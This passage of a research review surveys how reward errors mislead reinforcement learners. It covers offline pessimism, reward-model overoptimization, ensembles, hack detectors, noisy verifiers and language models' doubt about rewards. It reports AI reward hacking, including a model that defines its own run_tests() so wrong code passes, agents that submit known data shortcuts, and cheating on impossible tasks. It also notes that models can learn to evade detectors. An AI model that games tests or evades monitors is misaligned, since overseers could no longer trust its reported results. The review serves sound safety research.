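The negated reward penalizes Hopper for staying upright. Even so, agents trained with it on recordings of random play stayed upright for an average of 959 out of 1,000 steps, compared with 22 in the recordings. Their score of 30.5 is about what Hopper would earn by standing still, so they had not learned to hop. Agents trained with the negated reward on recordings of a partly trained policy did learn to hop.

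Li and colleagues explain this as a "survival instinct". A pessimistic agent assigns very low values to anything outside its data, so it tries to stay within the data for as long as possible. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent assumes a reward of −1 for every step outside the data, so that leaving the data has a value of −10. If all recorded rewards are zero, a path that leaves after 3 steps has a value of 0.9³ × −10 = −7.3. A path that leaves after 20 steps has a value of −1.2, and one that never leaves has a value of 0. If a negated reward instead gives −0.1 for every step spent upright, staying upright forever has a value of −1, which is much better than −7.3.

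This produces good behavior only if the data contain few bad ways to survive. The researchers call this a positive data bias, and they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will then do nearly as well as possible, even with a wrong reward. Such a bias is common because people often stop recording when a robot fails. Deleting the falls strengthened it here, because falling would otherwise have been one more recorded way to behave. The deletion therefore gave the agents information about the task that the wrong rewards did not.

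An encouraging interpretation of this result is that pessimism can protect an agent from a faulty reward. Li and colleagues also tested this kind of protection on a set of safety tasks by removing every unsafe step from the recordings and training ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The resulting agents performed about as well as the best specialized safety methods, but they were still unsafe on the tasks that involved moving in circles.

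Less encouragingly, the same agent may also ignore a correct reward. If the designers relabel the recordings to reward a better behavior that the data lack, the agent still has a strong incentive to avoid it. Li and colleagues warn that social biases in data may be hard to correct by changing the reward, for the same reason. The HalfCheetah recordings, however, contain many ways to keep going, with scores from 0 to nearly 100, and the agents needed the true reward to choose well among them.

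The scores probably overstate how much protection a designer could expect. For each dataset and each kind of reward, the researchers tried four settings, most of which changed the degree of pessimism, and kept the one with the highest true score, which a designer who had only the wrong reward could not do. Results also varied between algorithms. Conservative Q-learning scored only 2.0 on the partly trained Walker data with zero rewards, but it scored just 2.1 with the true rewards once the falls were removed, so removing them probably caused the low scores.

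### Offline learning without a penalty

An offline agent can still learn after training ends. *Offline RL Policies Should Be Trained to Be Adaptive* (Ghosh et al., 2022) treats whatever the training data leaves out as a hidden fact about the environment, which the agent may discover once it starts to act. The agent's policy therefore depends on everything it has seen so far, and a disappointing result can change its next choice.

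*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* illustrates the benefit with another bandit. The recordings contain only one option, which pays 1 half the time. A large enough penalty for uncertainty makes the agent choose that option forever. An agent without a penalty tries the other option briefly and then commits to the better one. For example, suppose the unknown option pays 0.1 or 0.9 on average, with equal probability, and ten tries are enough to tell which. Over 100 choices, the agent without a penalty earns 46 if the unknown option pays 0.1 and 90 if it pays 0.9, for an average of 68. The penalized agent earns 50 either way.

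Removing the penalty brings back the problem of inflated values. The paper's algorithm, NEUBAY, reduces the inflation by running its learned simulators for hundreds of steps. The value of a simulated run is the sum of its predicted rewards plus an estimate of the rewards after the run ends, which is the part most likely to be inflated. With γ = 0.99, this estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256. Long simulations can drift from reality, so NEUBAY ends a run when the predictions of its 100 simulators differ more than they ever do on the recorded data.

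The table compares NEUBAY and APE-V, the algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues, with three pessimistic methods. Each score is an average over Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. The recordings are newer versions of those used in the 2020 papers on MOPO and conservative Q-learning, so the scores differ from the ones in those papers.

| Recordings | Conservative Q-learning | MOPO | VIPO (2025) | APE-V | NEUBAY |
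|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 14.0 | 25.9 | 32.0 | 25.6 | 31.9 |
| A policy's training history | 69.5 | 87.1 | 95.1 | 82.0 | 94.0 |
| Partly trained policy | 62.8 | 73.3 | 93.6 | No Hopper score | 79.7 |
| Partly trained and expert policies | 100.3 | 95.1 | 113.6 | 105.7 | 115.0 |

NEUBAY averages 80.1 over all 12 datasets, compared with 83.6 for VIPO, the best pessimistic method. The whole difference comes from one dataset, Hopper with a partly trained policy, where NEUBAY scored 54.2 and VIPO 107.7. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY raised its score there to 105.8.

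Results on other tasks also depended on the data. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage. On a set of maze tasks it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best pessimistic method that also learns a simulator. Adding a penalty made NEUBAY even worse on those tasks, so a lack of pessimism does not explain the gap.

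Across the 12 datasets in the table, a small penalty barely changed NEUBAY's average score, while the largest tested reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4. The best penalty varied by task. The researchers tuned two other settings for each dataset by testing agents on the real task, as developers of competing methods commonly do, so these scores don't measure what a designer could achieve from recordings alone.

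### Giving surprising successes more weight

Some training methods do the opposite of doubting a surprising success. Policy gradient methods make an action more likely if its reward was above a baseline, such as the average, and less likely if it was below. The difference between the reward and the baseline is the action's advantage. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, also takes into account how unlikely the action was:

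delight = advantage × −ln(probability of the action)

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−delight))

The method multiplies each ordinary update by this weight.

| Probability of the action | Weight if the advantage is +1 | Weight if the advantage is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A success with a 1% action therefore counts 100 times as much as a failure with it. Osband reasons that the policy already avoids the action, so it learns little from another failure. A success is a discovery, and making the action more likely gives the agent more chances to learn from it.

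In *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction*, Osband (2026) tested the method on a small language model that had to reverse a sequence of tokens. In one test, the reward penalized partial progress, and Osband inserted perfect solutions into one in every 1,000 episodes. Only the delightful method made meaningful progress at that rate. Two of the three alternatives needed about one in 100, which shows how much a method can lose by giving rare successes too little weight.

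Another test replaced 1% of rewards with a coin flip between 0 and 1. The delightful method still reached substantially lower error than the alternatives, and its error stayed low at corruption rates up to about 1%. But the alternatives had high error at every corruption rate tested, including the lowest, so they may just have been learning more slowly, which makes the comparison weaker evidence of robustness. Random corruption is also relatively easy to withstand, because a false reward is as likely to follow one answer as another, so the errors tend to cancel out over many updates.

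Errors that favor a particular action are more dangerous. Osband (2026), in *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, gives the example of a safe option that always pays $1 and a slot machine that pays $50 with a probability of 1% and nothing otherwise. The machine is worth only $0.50 per play. Suppose the policy plays it 1% of the time and the baseline is $1. A win has an advantage of 49 and a loss has an advantage of −1, so the average push toward the machine is:

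- ordinary policy gradient: 0.01 × 49 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.50
- delightful policy gradient: 0.01 × 49 × 1 − 0.99 × 1 × 0.01 = +0.48

The weighting reverses the direction of learning, so the agent starts to play the machine more. Osband recommends keeping advantages close to 1 in size. Dividing all the payouts by 50 does this, but the average update is then about zero, so the agent still doesn't learn to avoid the machine.

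The same paper tested this on recognizing handwritten digits, with random noise added to the reward whenever the model answered "0". The delightful method did better than the ordinary one when the noise had a standard deviation below 1, which was the reward for a correct answer. Near 1, its performance collapsed, while the ordinary method got worse gradually. When every answer had equally noisy rewards, the two methods got worse together.

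Osband points out that a single reward and the action's probability are not enough to distinguish a breakthrough from a lucky draw. Repeating the action can distinguish them, which is why optimism works in the two-armed bandit. Osband calls the problem "false delight", includes reward hacking among its causes, and suggests monitoring the samples with the highest delight.

### When to try the option

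The choice between optimism and pessimism depends first on whether the agent can test the option. If it can, even a small chance of success may justify a try. Suppose a known option returns 0.5 and the agent has 1,000 choices left. A new option might return 0.8, which would add 300 over those choices, and a single try would show whether it does. If a failed try loses only the 0.5 the agent would otherwise have received, the try is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 0.17%.

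Whether the agent can recover from a mistake also matters. If a failed try ends the run, the agent loses the 500 it would have earned from the known option, and the required chance of success rises to 62.5%. A bad kernel wastes a few seconds on a test machine, but a bad dose of medicine may do permanent harm. The NEUBAY paper suggests restoring the penalty in safety-critical settings.

Both calculations assume that the test measures what it is meant to measure. Repeated timings would not expose the ReLU shortcut, so optimistic and pessimistic agents would both settle on it. Delight would speed this up. If a policy tries an exploit once in 1,000 runs and the exploit scores 0.5 above the baseline, the update gets a weight of 0.97.

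## Whether doubt holds up when an agent is trained against it

A simple way to keep training from reinforcing an exploit is to subtract a penalty from any reward that looks suspicious. The agent then learns to maximize the reward minus the penalty, so if the penalty doesn't cover some kind of error, training will favor behavior that leads to that error. A penalty that works well on an agent's current behavior may therefore fail once the agent has trained against it.

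### A true reward that rises and then falls

Much of the evidence comes from language models optimized against reward models. Measuring how a reward model fails is expensive because people have to judge new answers as the language model changes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They had it pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and used these choices to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

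The proxy's score kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then fell. The researchers measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. These curves fit the true reward, measured from the original model's average:

best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β ln d)

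Here α reflects how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors later reduce it. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

The best stopping point is where the true reward peaks, which for best-of-n is d = α/2β. The gain is gone at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples, and the gain disappears at d = 4, after about 24 million. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak's distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

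Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The true reward peaked at almost the same divergence whether the language model had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues warn that none of these models was capable enough to manipulate its proxy, so the curves may not hold for stronger models.

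If the proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the shrinkage formula would apply, and a higher proxy score would always mean a higher true reward on average. The fall in true reward therefore needs another explanation, such as heavy-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization leads to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

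The usual defense, a penalty on the divergence, did little in these experiments. It had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early, though the researchers suspect that this result depends on their settings. Collecting new judgments may help more. Suppose developers divide the optimization into k equal rounds and train a new proxy on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the formula becomes:

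true reward = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With two rounds, the peak is then twice as high and twice as far away. This scaling can hold only up to some number of rounds, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people. One test question asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, its top answer was about a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower than the sponge. But out of 30,000, its top answer was about a pothole, and the gold model scored that 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge.

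### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the amount of preference data affects these curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons mentions at most 2M answers and contains no information about the rest. Even a perfect reading of the data can therefore do no better than find the best of those 2M answers. Separately, a policy with divergence K from the original can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its data are. Together, these limits give:

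gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

Here p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p = 1, a thousand comparisons can support a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million can support 5.4σ. With a thousand comparisons, increasing the divergence beyond about 7.6 cannot raise this limit and risks overoptimization. Developers should therefore let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

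To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and found the highest true reward that best-of-n could reach with each proxy. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the data support slow growth more clearly than they support the exact formula. The experiments also covered a method that reweights sampled answers, but not reinforcement learning, where overoptimization may begin at a different divergence.

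### Scoring answers with several reward models

A limit on divergence treats all unusual answers alike. An ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same answer, is more selective, because disagreement among its members may indicate that a high score is wrong. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, each with a different data order and different random starting weights in the final layer. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

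The invented scores below show how these rules treat three answers.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Overrated by one model | 4.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Overrated by all five | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

The mean selects the second answer over the ordinary one, while the two cautious rules reject it. All three rules select the answer that every model overrates.

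Coste and colleagues tested the rules much as Gao and colleagues had tested single proxies, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters. With best-of-n on up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final true reward by about 30% over a single reward model. The improvement was about 75% when the researchers mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among people. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimization with best-of-n, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

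Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, training on the mean increased the variance among the five scores by about 2.5 times, while training with the variance penalty increased it by only about 20%. The variance penalty thus kept the language model among answers on which the reward models agreed, which is useful as long as their agreement doesn't come from a shared error.

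### Mistakes that every model makes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined whether the members of an ensemble differ enough for this to work. Reward models usually start from the same pretrained language model, so they may inherit the same errors. The researchers pretrained five models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, and trained five reward models from each. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with those whose members shared it.

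Eisenstein and colleagues first had to make the models' scores comparable. Preference data determine only the difference between two answers' scores, so one model might score a pair 1 and 2 while another scored it 101 and 102. The minimum would then always come from the first model. To prevent this, they added a training term that keeps scores close to zero.

The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but their scores differed much more on optimized answers, especially if the models had different pretraining. In summarizing Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single large reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with different pretraining raised it to 90%. Taking the mean of the ensemble's scores usually worked about as well as the more cautious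 ways of combining them, and taking the minimum worked worse overall.

Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent reward hacking. In one set of preference data, about 8% of the answers were formatted as lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were. Summaries became twice as long when the ensemble scored their quality. When it scored their factual accuracy, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers, so there was less in them that could be wrong.

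Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers that are hard to tell apart, but underestimate it for answers far from the training data. If preferred summaries are slightly longer than rejected ones, every member of the ensemble may learn to favor length, even in summaries much longer than any it has seen. The members then agree because their data share this pattern. The 20 value estimates for the Hopper robot failed in the same way because they all came from the same recordings.

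An evaluator can also share the error. The larger reward model used to judge the results was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Judging the same policies with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, revealed more reward hacking. Tests are therefore less reliable when the evaluator and the reward models were trained on similar data.

Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one network with three output layers performed about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles resisted hacking better when each member had its own small set of added weights throughout the network than when members differed only in their output layers. Neither change adds evidence about what people want.

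Pessimistic methods can also use an explicit lower bound on the reward. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on the most likely reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, if the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough. InferenceTimePessimism from 2025 and the 2026 penalty for unusual answers, both described earlier, apply when a system selects among finished answers. The language model does not change, so it cannot learn to produce answers that escape the penalty, although a large sample may still contain some.

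### Penalizing or discarding suspected hacks

Developers can use a detector to flag particular solutions as hacks instead of adjusting every score. *Steering RL Training* compares two ways of using such a detector while training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on programming problems. The prompt includes the name of the function that will check the solution, run_tests(). If the model defines its own run_tests() in its solution, that function replaces the real one, and a wrong solution can earn full reward.

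Before training, the model replaced the tests with its own, or tried to, only 0.09% of the time. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end, 79% of its solutions were wrong but passed its own tests, and another 14% were correct but replaced the tests anyway.

The first intervention was a penalty equal in size to the reward for a correct solution. The second, screening, removed flagged solutions from the training update. With a perfect detector, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Some hacking remained under screening because correct solutions that also replaced the tests stayed in the training data, so the model kept learning to replace them. Both interventions produced models that programmed better than a model trained without the loophole, and the researchers could not explain why.

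The researchers simulated imperfect detectors by adding random errors to the perfect detector's verdicts. A correct solution earned 3 points, and using the right format earned 0.5. The table shows average rewards, assuming every solution has the right format and the detector is equally likely to misjudge a hack and an honest solution.

| Detector accuracy | Penalty | Hack | Honest but wrong | Honest and correct |
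|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 70% | 3 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 2.6 |

With 90% accuracy and a penalty of 3, a hack earns more reward than an honest failure, so training can reinforce hacking on problems the model cannot solve. One of the three runs with this setting ended in widespread hacking, and the average hacking rate was 15%. Raising the penalty to 4 would make an honest failure earn more than a hack. With 70% accuracy, the penalty would have to exceed 7.5 to do the same, and false alarms would then reduce the reward for a correct solution by more than 2 points on average.

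With a detector that was 70% accurate, none of the penalty runs ended in widespread hacking, even though hacking was better rewarded than at 90%. Most runs either avoided hacking almost completely or reached a rate of 40 to 60%, so a few early hacks that go undetected may decide the outcome. The study found no statistically significant relationship between detector accuracy and hacking, and with only three runs per setting, it cannot show that a more accurate detector prevents more hacking.

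Accuracy had a clearer effect on programming skill. Across runs, accuracy correlated with the share of problems the model could solve after training, at 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. A false alarm discards a good example under screening, but it trains the model to avoid good solutions under a penalty. At the same accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties.

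Penalties were better than screening at preventing hacking. Only one penalty run ended with a hacking rate above 20%, compared with four screening runs. Screening can fail suddenly because it shrinks the set of solutions used for each update. If the detector discards more than half of them, a few missed hacks can dominate what remains.

A detector's overall accuracy can also be misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model used as a detector, judged only about half of the solutions correctly during training but caught roughly 85 to 95% of the hacks. As a penalty, it still gave some protection, but it impaired the trained model's programming skill. Another detector was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. It was about 80% accurate during training, yet no model learned to hack in the runs that used it as a penalty, a better result than with the artificial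 90% detector. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected an earlier stage of hacking, but they did not establish this.

Training against a detector can also teach a model to avoid detection instead of the behavior.

### Random errors and errors an agent can exploit

How often a reward is wrong matters less than whether the agent can learn when it will be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic verifiers, calls an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct. A systematic error depends on another property, such as the answer's format or a keyword. The review calls a systematic error exploitable if it rewards wrong answers and the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

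Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of a model's wrong answers. If the errors are random, it will still accept about 1% of them throughout training. If the verifier instead accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, and 1% of them contain it at first, the model can learn to use the phrase every time. The verifier would then accept all of the model's wrong answers, although its initial error rate was the same as in the random case.

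Random errors mainly weaken the learning signal. If a verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate of ρ₊ and rejects correct ones at a rate of ρ₋, then:

average reward for a correct answer − average reward for a wrong one = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

With error rates of 10% and 20%, the difference between the average rewards for correct and incorrect answers is 0.7 instead of 1. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, under a common training method, the model improves on its starting point as long as this difference is positive, but settles at a lower accuracy than it would with correct rewards. Estimating the error rates and correcting for them improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on math and 1.5 on programming.

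In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with random errors in the grading. At each step, the model wrote a group of solutions to a problem, and each solution's advantage was calculated by comparing its reward with the group's average. In the main experiment, the researchers sometimes reversed the test results for the whole group. Doing this with probability p multiplies each solution's advantage by 1 − 2p on average, so a 20% error rate leaves 60% of the signal.

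The model scored 0.890 on new problems after training with correct rewards. Reward error rates of up to 20% lowered the score by less than 1 percentage point, a rate of 30% lowered it by 2 points, and rates of 40% and above lowered it substantially. The true loss at 20% may be larger, because the 95% confidence interval includes a loss of 2.9 points. Reversing the results of individual solutions seemed to do more harm than reversing whole groups at the same rate, though this comparison used only a few runs.

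These errors changed every time the model returned to a problem, so the model had no pattern to exploit. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a judge, a language model that predicted whether each solution would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, even as the judge's rewards kept rising. This resembles the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, but Plesner and colleagues did only one run with each judge and did not establish that the model was exploiting the judge's errors.

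*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests such errors more directly, with verifiers that reward wrong answers containing a trigger. When the trigger "python" always earned a reward, training collapsed. When it earned one 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. One Qwen model began to collapse, then partly recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than with correct rewards.

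Making an exploit less reliable may be enough protection when every correct answer earns 1, because an exploit that works half the time earns only 0.5 on average. It protects less when the reward has no upper limit. If the KernelBench tests had included negative numbers half the time, the ReLU shortcut would still have earned an average reward of 187.

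## Whether language models learn sound doubt about their rewards

Penalties and detectors mostly cover errors that designers foresee. A language model that checked its own rewards for errors might catch ones they miss, because it can often read the task, the test and its own solution together. It would need to distinguish faulty rewards from sound ones, since rejecting a sound reward can do as much harm as accepting a faulty one. It would also have to act on its doubts, including on tasks unlike those in its training.

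### A scorekeeper who might be lying

In September 2026, Nik Khah tested whether such doubt is accurate with a game based on the corrupted-reward problem, in which no amount of ordinary reward can show whether the rewards are correct. A player chooses between two options, M and W. In every round exactly one of them is worth a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result.

| Round | Choice | Points reported |
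|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | 1 |
| 2 | W | 0 |
| 3 | M | 1 |
| 4 | W | 0 |
| 5 | M | 0 |
| 6 | W | 1 |

Through round 4, the reports are accurate and M is the option that gives the reward. After that, the options may have swapped values, the scorekeeper may have started reporting the opposite of every result, or both or neither may have happened. The last two reports are equally consistent with a swap that was reported accurately and with no swap but reversed reports.

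A verified record of one round's true score is enough to tell whether the scorekeeper is lying or the options have swapped, because a scorekeeper who starts lying in this game lies every time. The scorekeeper reported 0 points for round 5. If the record also shows 0, the scorekeeper is honest and the options have swapped. If it shows 1, the scorekeeper is lying.

Nik Khah gave three open language models 64 versions of the game, each in four wordings, and asked them to reply with one letter for "honest" or another for "lying". Apart from the record, a swap with an honest scorekeeper and a lie without a swap produced byte-for-byte identical histories, as did the other two situations. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

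| What happened after round 4 | Correct verdict | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Honest | 84.4% | 61.7% | 74.2% |
| The options swapped | Honest | 75.8% | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| The scorekeeper began lying | Lying | 93.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Both | Lying | 93.8% | 100% | 99.6% |

Qwen2.5-72B identified every lying scorekeeper, but it also judged an honest scorekeeper to be lying 38% of the time when nothing had changed. Llama-3.1-70B made the same mistake 26% of the time.

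False accusations at these rates would make the model's verdict nearly useless wherever liars are rare. If 1% of scorekeepers lied, a model that caught all of them and accused 38% of the honest ones would be right in only 2.6% of its accusations. An agent that acted on those accusations would mostly reverse correct rewards.

The larger Qwen model always answered correctly when the prompt stated outright that nothing had changed, so it had not misread the game. Without a record, it relied heavily on the rule of treating any change in the reports as a lie, which is right half the time. With a record, it agreed with that rule only 55% of the time and was right 76% of the time, so it was not just applying the rule. Telling the models that swaps and lies were about equally common did not make them noticeably fairer to honest scorekeepers.

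Irrelevant details greatly affected how often the models cleared honest scorekeepers. The two Qwen models did so 24 to 35 percentage points less often when the record covered round 6 instead of round 5. For Llama, changing the letter that stood for "honest" shifted the rate by 21 to 32 points. Neither detail changed any model's accuracy on lying scorekeepers by more than 3.5 points.

When the prompt stated that nothing had changed, Llama called the scorekeeper a liar 4% of the time. Adding a record that matched the scorekeeper's report raised this to 29%, even though the record confirmed what was already in the prompt.

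Nik Khah set rules in advance for discounting unreliable results, and read strictly, they exclude much of the evidence. The two larger models' results on histories with a swap don't count, because both models scored below 90% even when the prompt stated the answer. Llama's result for unchanged histories fails a different rule, because the model did better with the record alone than with the record and the answer together. The 38% result still counts, as do the results for the smaller Qwen model.

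The models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, which left them no room to reason. A newer model that reasons first might well solve a puzzle this short. Testing this would be cheap, since the whole experiment cost $13.19 in rented computing.

### Finding an exploit in a long conversation

Exploits in real work can rarely be identified from a single line. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a test built from 517 conversations between users and coding agents. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the conversations, which average 26 messages, and three software engineers reviewed them. Exploits appear in 268 of the conversations, such as extending a time limit instead of making the code faster.

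GPT-5.2 did best of the six language models tested, scoring 45% when it judged one conversation at a time and 63% when it judged ten together. These figures are averages of two F1 scores, one for exploits and one for honest work, though the paper sometimes describes them as the share of exploits detected. With this mix of conversations, flipping a coin would score about 50%. A detector that never flagged honest work as an exploit could score 63% by catching only about 35% of the exploits.

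Comparing conversations probably helps because it gives the model examples of ordinary work. The models were better at naming the type of exploit when 90% of the conversations in a group were honest than when 25% were. Comparison may therefore help least once an exploit has spread through a training run, because most of the other solutions would contain it.

The models recognized tampering with tests fairly well, but they struggled with exploits that depended on what the user wanted. They often excused an exploit if the user had accepted the work or if the agent had admitted a weakness in it.

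False accusations were less of a problem in TRACE than in the scorekeeper game. The three best models all wrongly flagged the same honest conversation only 3.5% of the time. The game gave models the decisive evidence, while in TRACE they had to find it, so whether a model doubts too much or too little may depend on the task. Deshpande and colleagues tested models current in January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

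### Recognizing a fault without acting on it

The second part of Nik Khah's game tested whether correctly identifying a lying scorekeeper affects a model's choices. In rounds 7 and 8, the player tries two new options, C and D, and the scorekeeper reports 1 point for C and 0 for D. If the scorekeeper is lying, D is the better option. Even in games where the Qwen models had correctly identified a liar, they chose the liar's favored option at least 80% of the time. Llama did so 56 to 63% of the time.

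The gap may exist partly because the models answered the two questions in separate prompts. When they chose, they had no written diagnosis to refer to, so they had to work out that the scorekeeper was lying and reverse the report in a single step.

Agents that can reason and keep notes show a similar gap. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) tested seven agents on prediction problems whose data contained a shortcut. In one problem, each record comes from a source, such as a user or device, and each source has its own offset that the other data cannot predict. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can do well on the public test by looking up each source's average in the training data. This fails on a hidden test with new sources.

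The agents used such shortcuts in 57% of runs. Not all of those runs clearly involved cheating, because the basic instructions asked for the best score on the public test, and looking up past averages is reasonable if the same sources will appear again. But in half the runs, the instructions also warned against relying on duplicates or overlapping sources, so the last column below is better evidence of a failure to act on doubt.

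| Agent | Shortcut rate, basic instructions | Shortcut rate, with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Average of all seven | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges classified as reward hacking, but awareness did not always lead to doubt. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of its hacking runs and explicitly questioned its validity in only 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 35% of its hacking runs but still submitted the solution. In a further test, Prasad and colleagues asked agents to assess the validity of every experiment as they logged it, but the hacking rate was about 56% with or without that request.

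Following a bad signal can be worse than having no signal. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents whose tools return correct evidence, misleading evidence or nothing, and finds that the main danger is misleading feedback that repeatedly redirects an agent until it cannot recover.

### Training models to report problems

Because asking an agent to check itself had little effect, some researchers have tried training models to report what they did. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a separate "observer" role to the language model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's weights and answers questions about the assistant's behavior. The researchers trained it on questions such as how the assistant would respond to a prompt, taking the correct answers from the assistant's actual responses.

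The researchers then tested the observer on five kinds of misbehavior, none of which was a training task. One kind involved programming problems with flawed tests that no correct solution could pass. The assistant's instructions were to leave the tests alone and flag any faulty ones for a person. In one case, the assistant reasoned that because it could not modify the tests, it needed to create a file that a faulty test expected. The observer had to distinguish steps like this from earlier, honest ones.

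The main measure was AUROC, roughly the chance that a method ranks a case of misbehavior as more suspicious than an acceptable one.

| Method | Average AUROC over five tests |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

Two larger models trained on the same questions scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing the assistant's weights helps. The flawed-test set had only 40 examples, so the average is more reliable than the result on that set.

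An accurate observer does not stop the assistant from cheating. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer, as models can with other detectors. They contrast their method with OpenAI's work on confessions, which trains the assistant itself to admit misbehavior but, they note, teaches only one kind of report.

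Tests with impossible tasks measure whether a model cheats when honest work cannot succeed. *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarizes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these cheating rates from tests outside the training environments:

| Impossible task | Instruction not to cheat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
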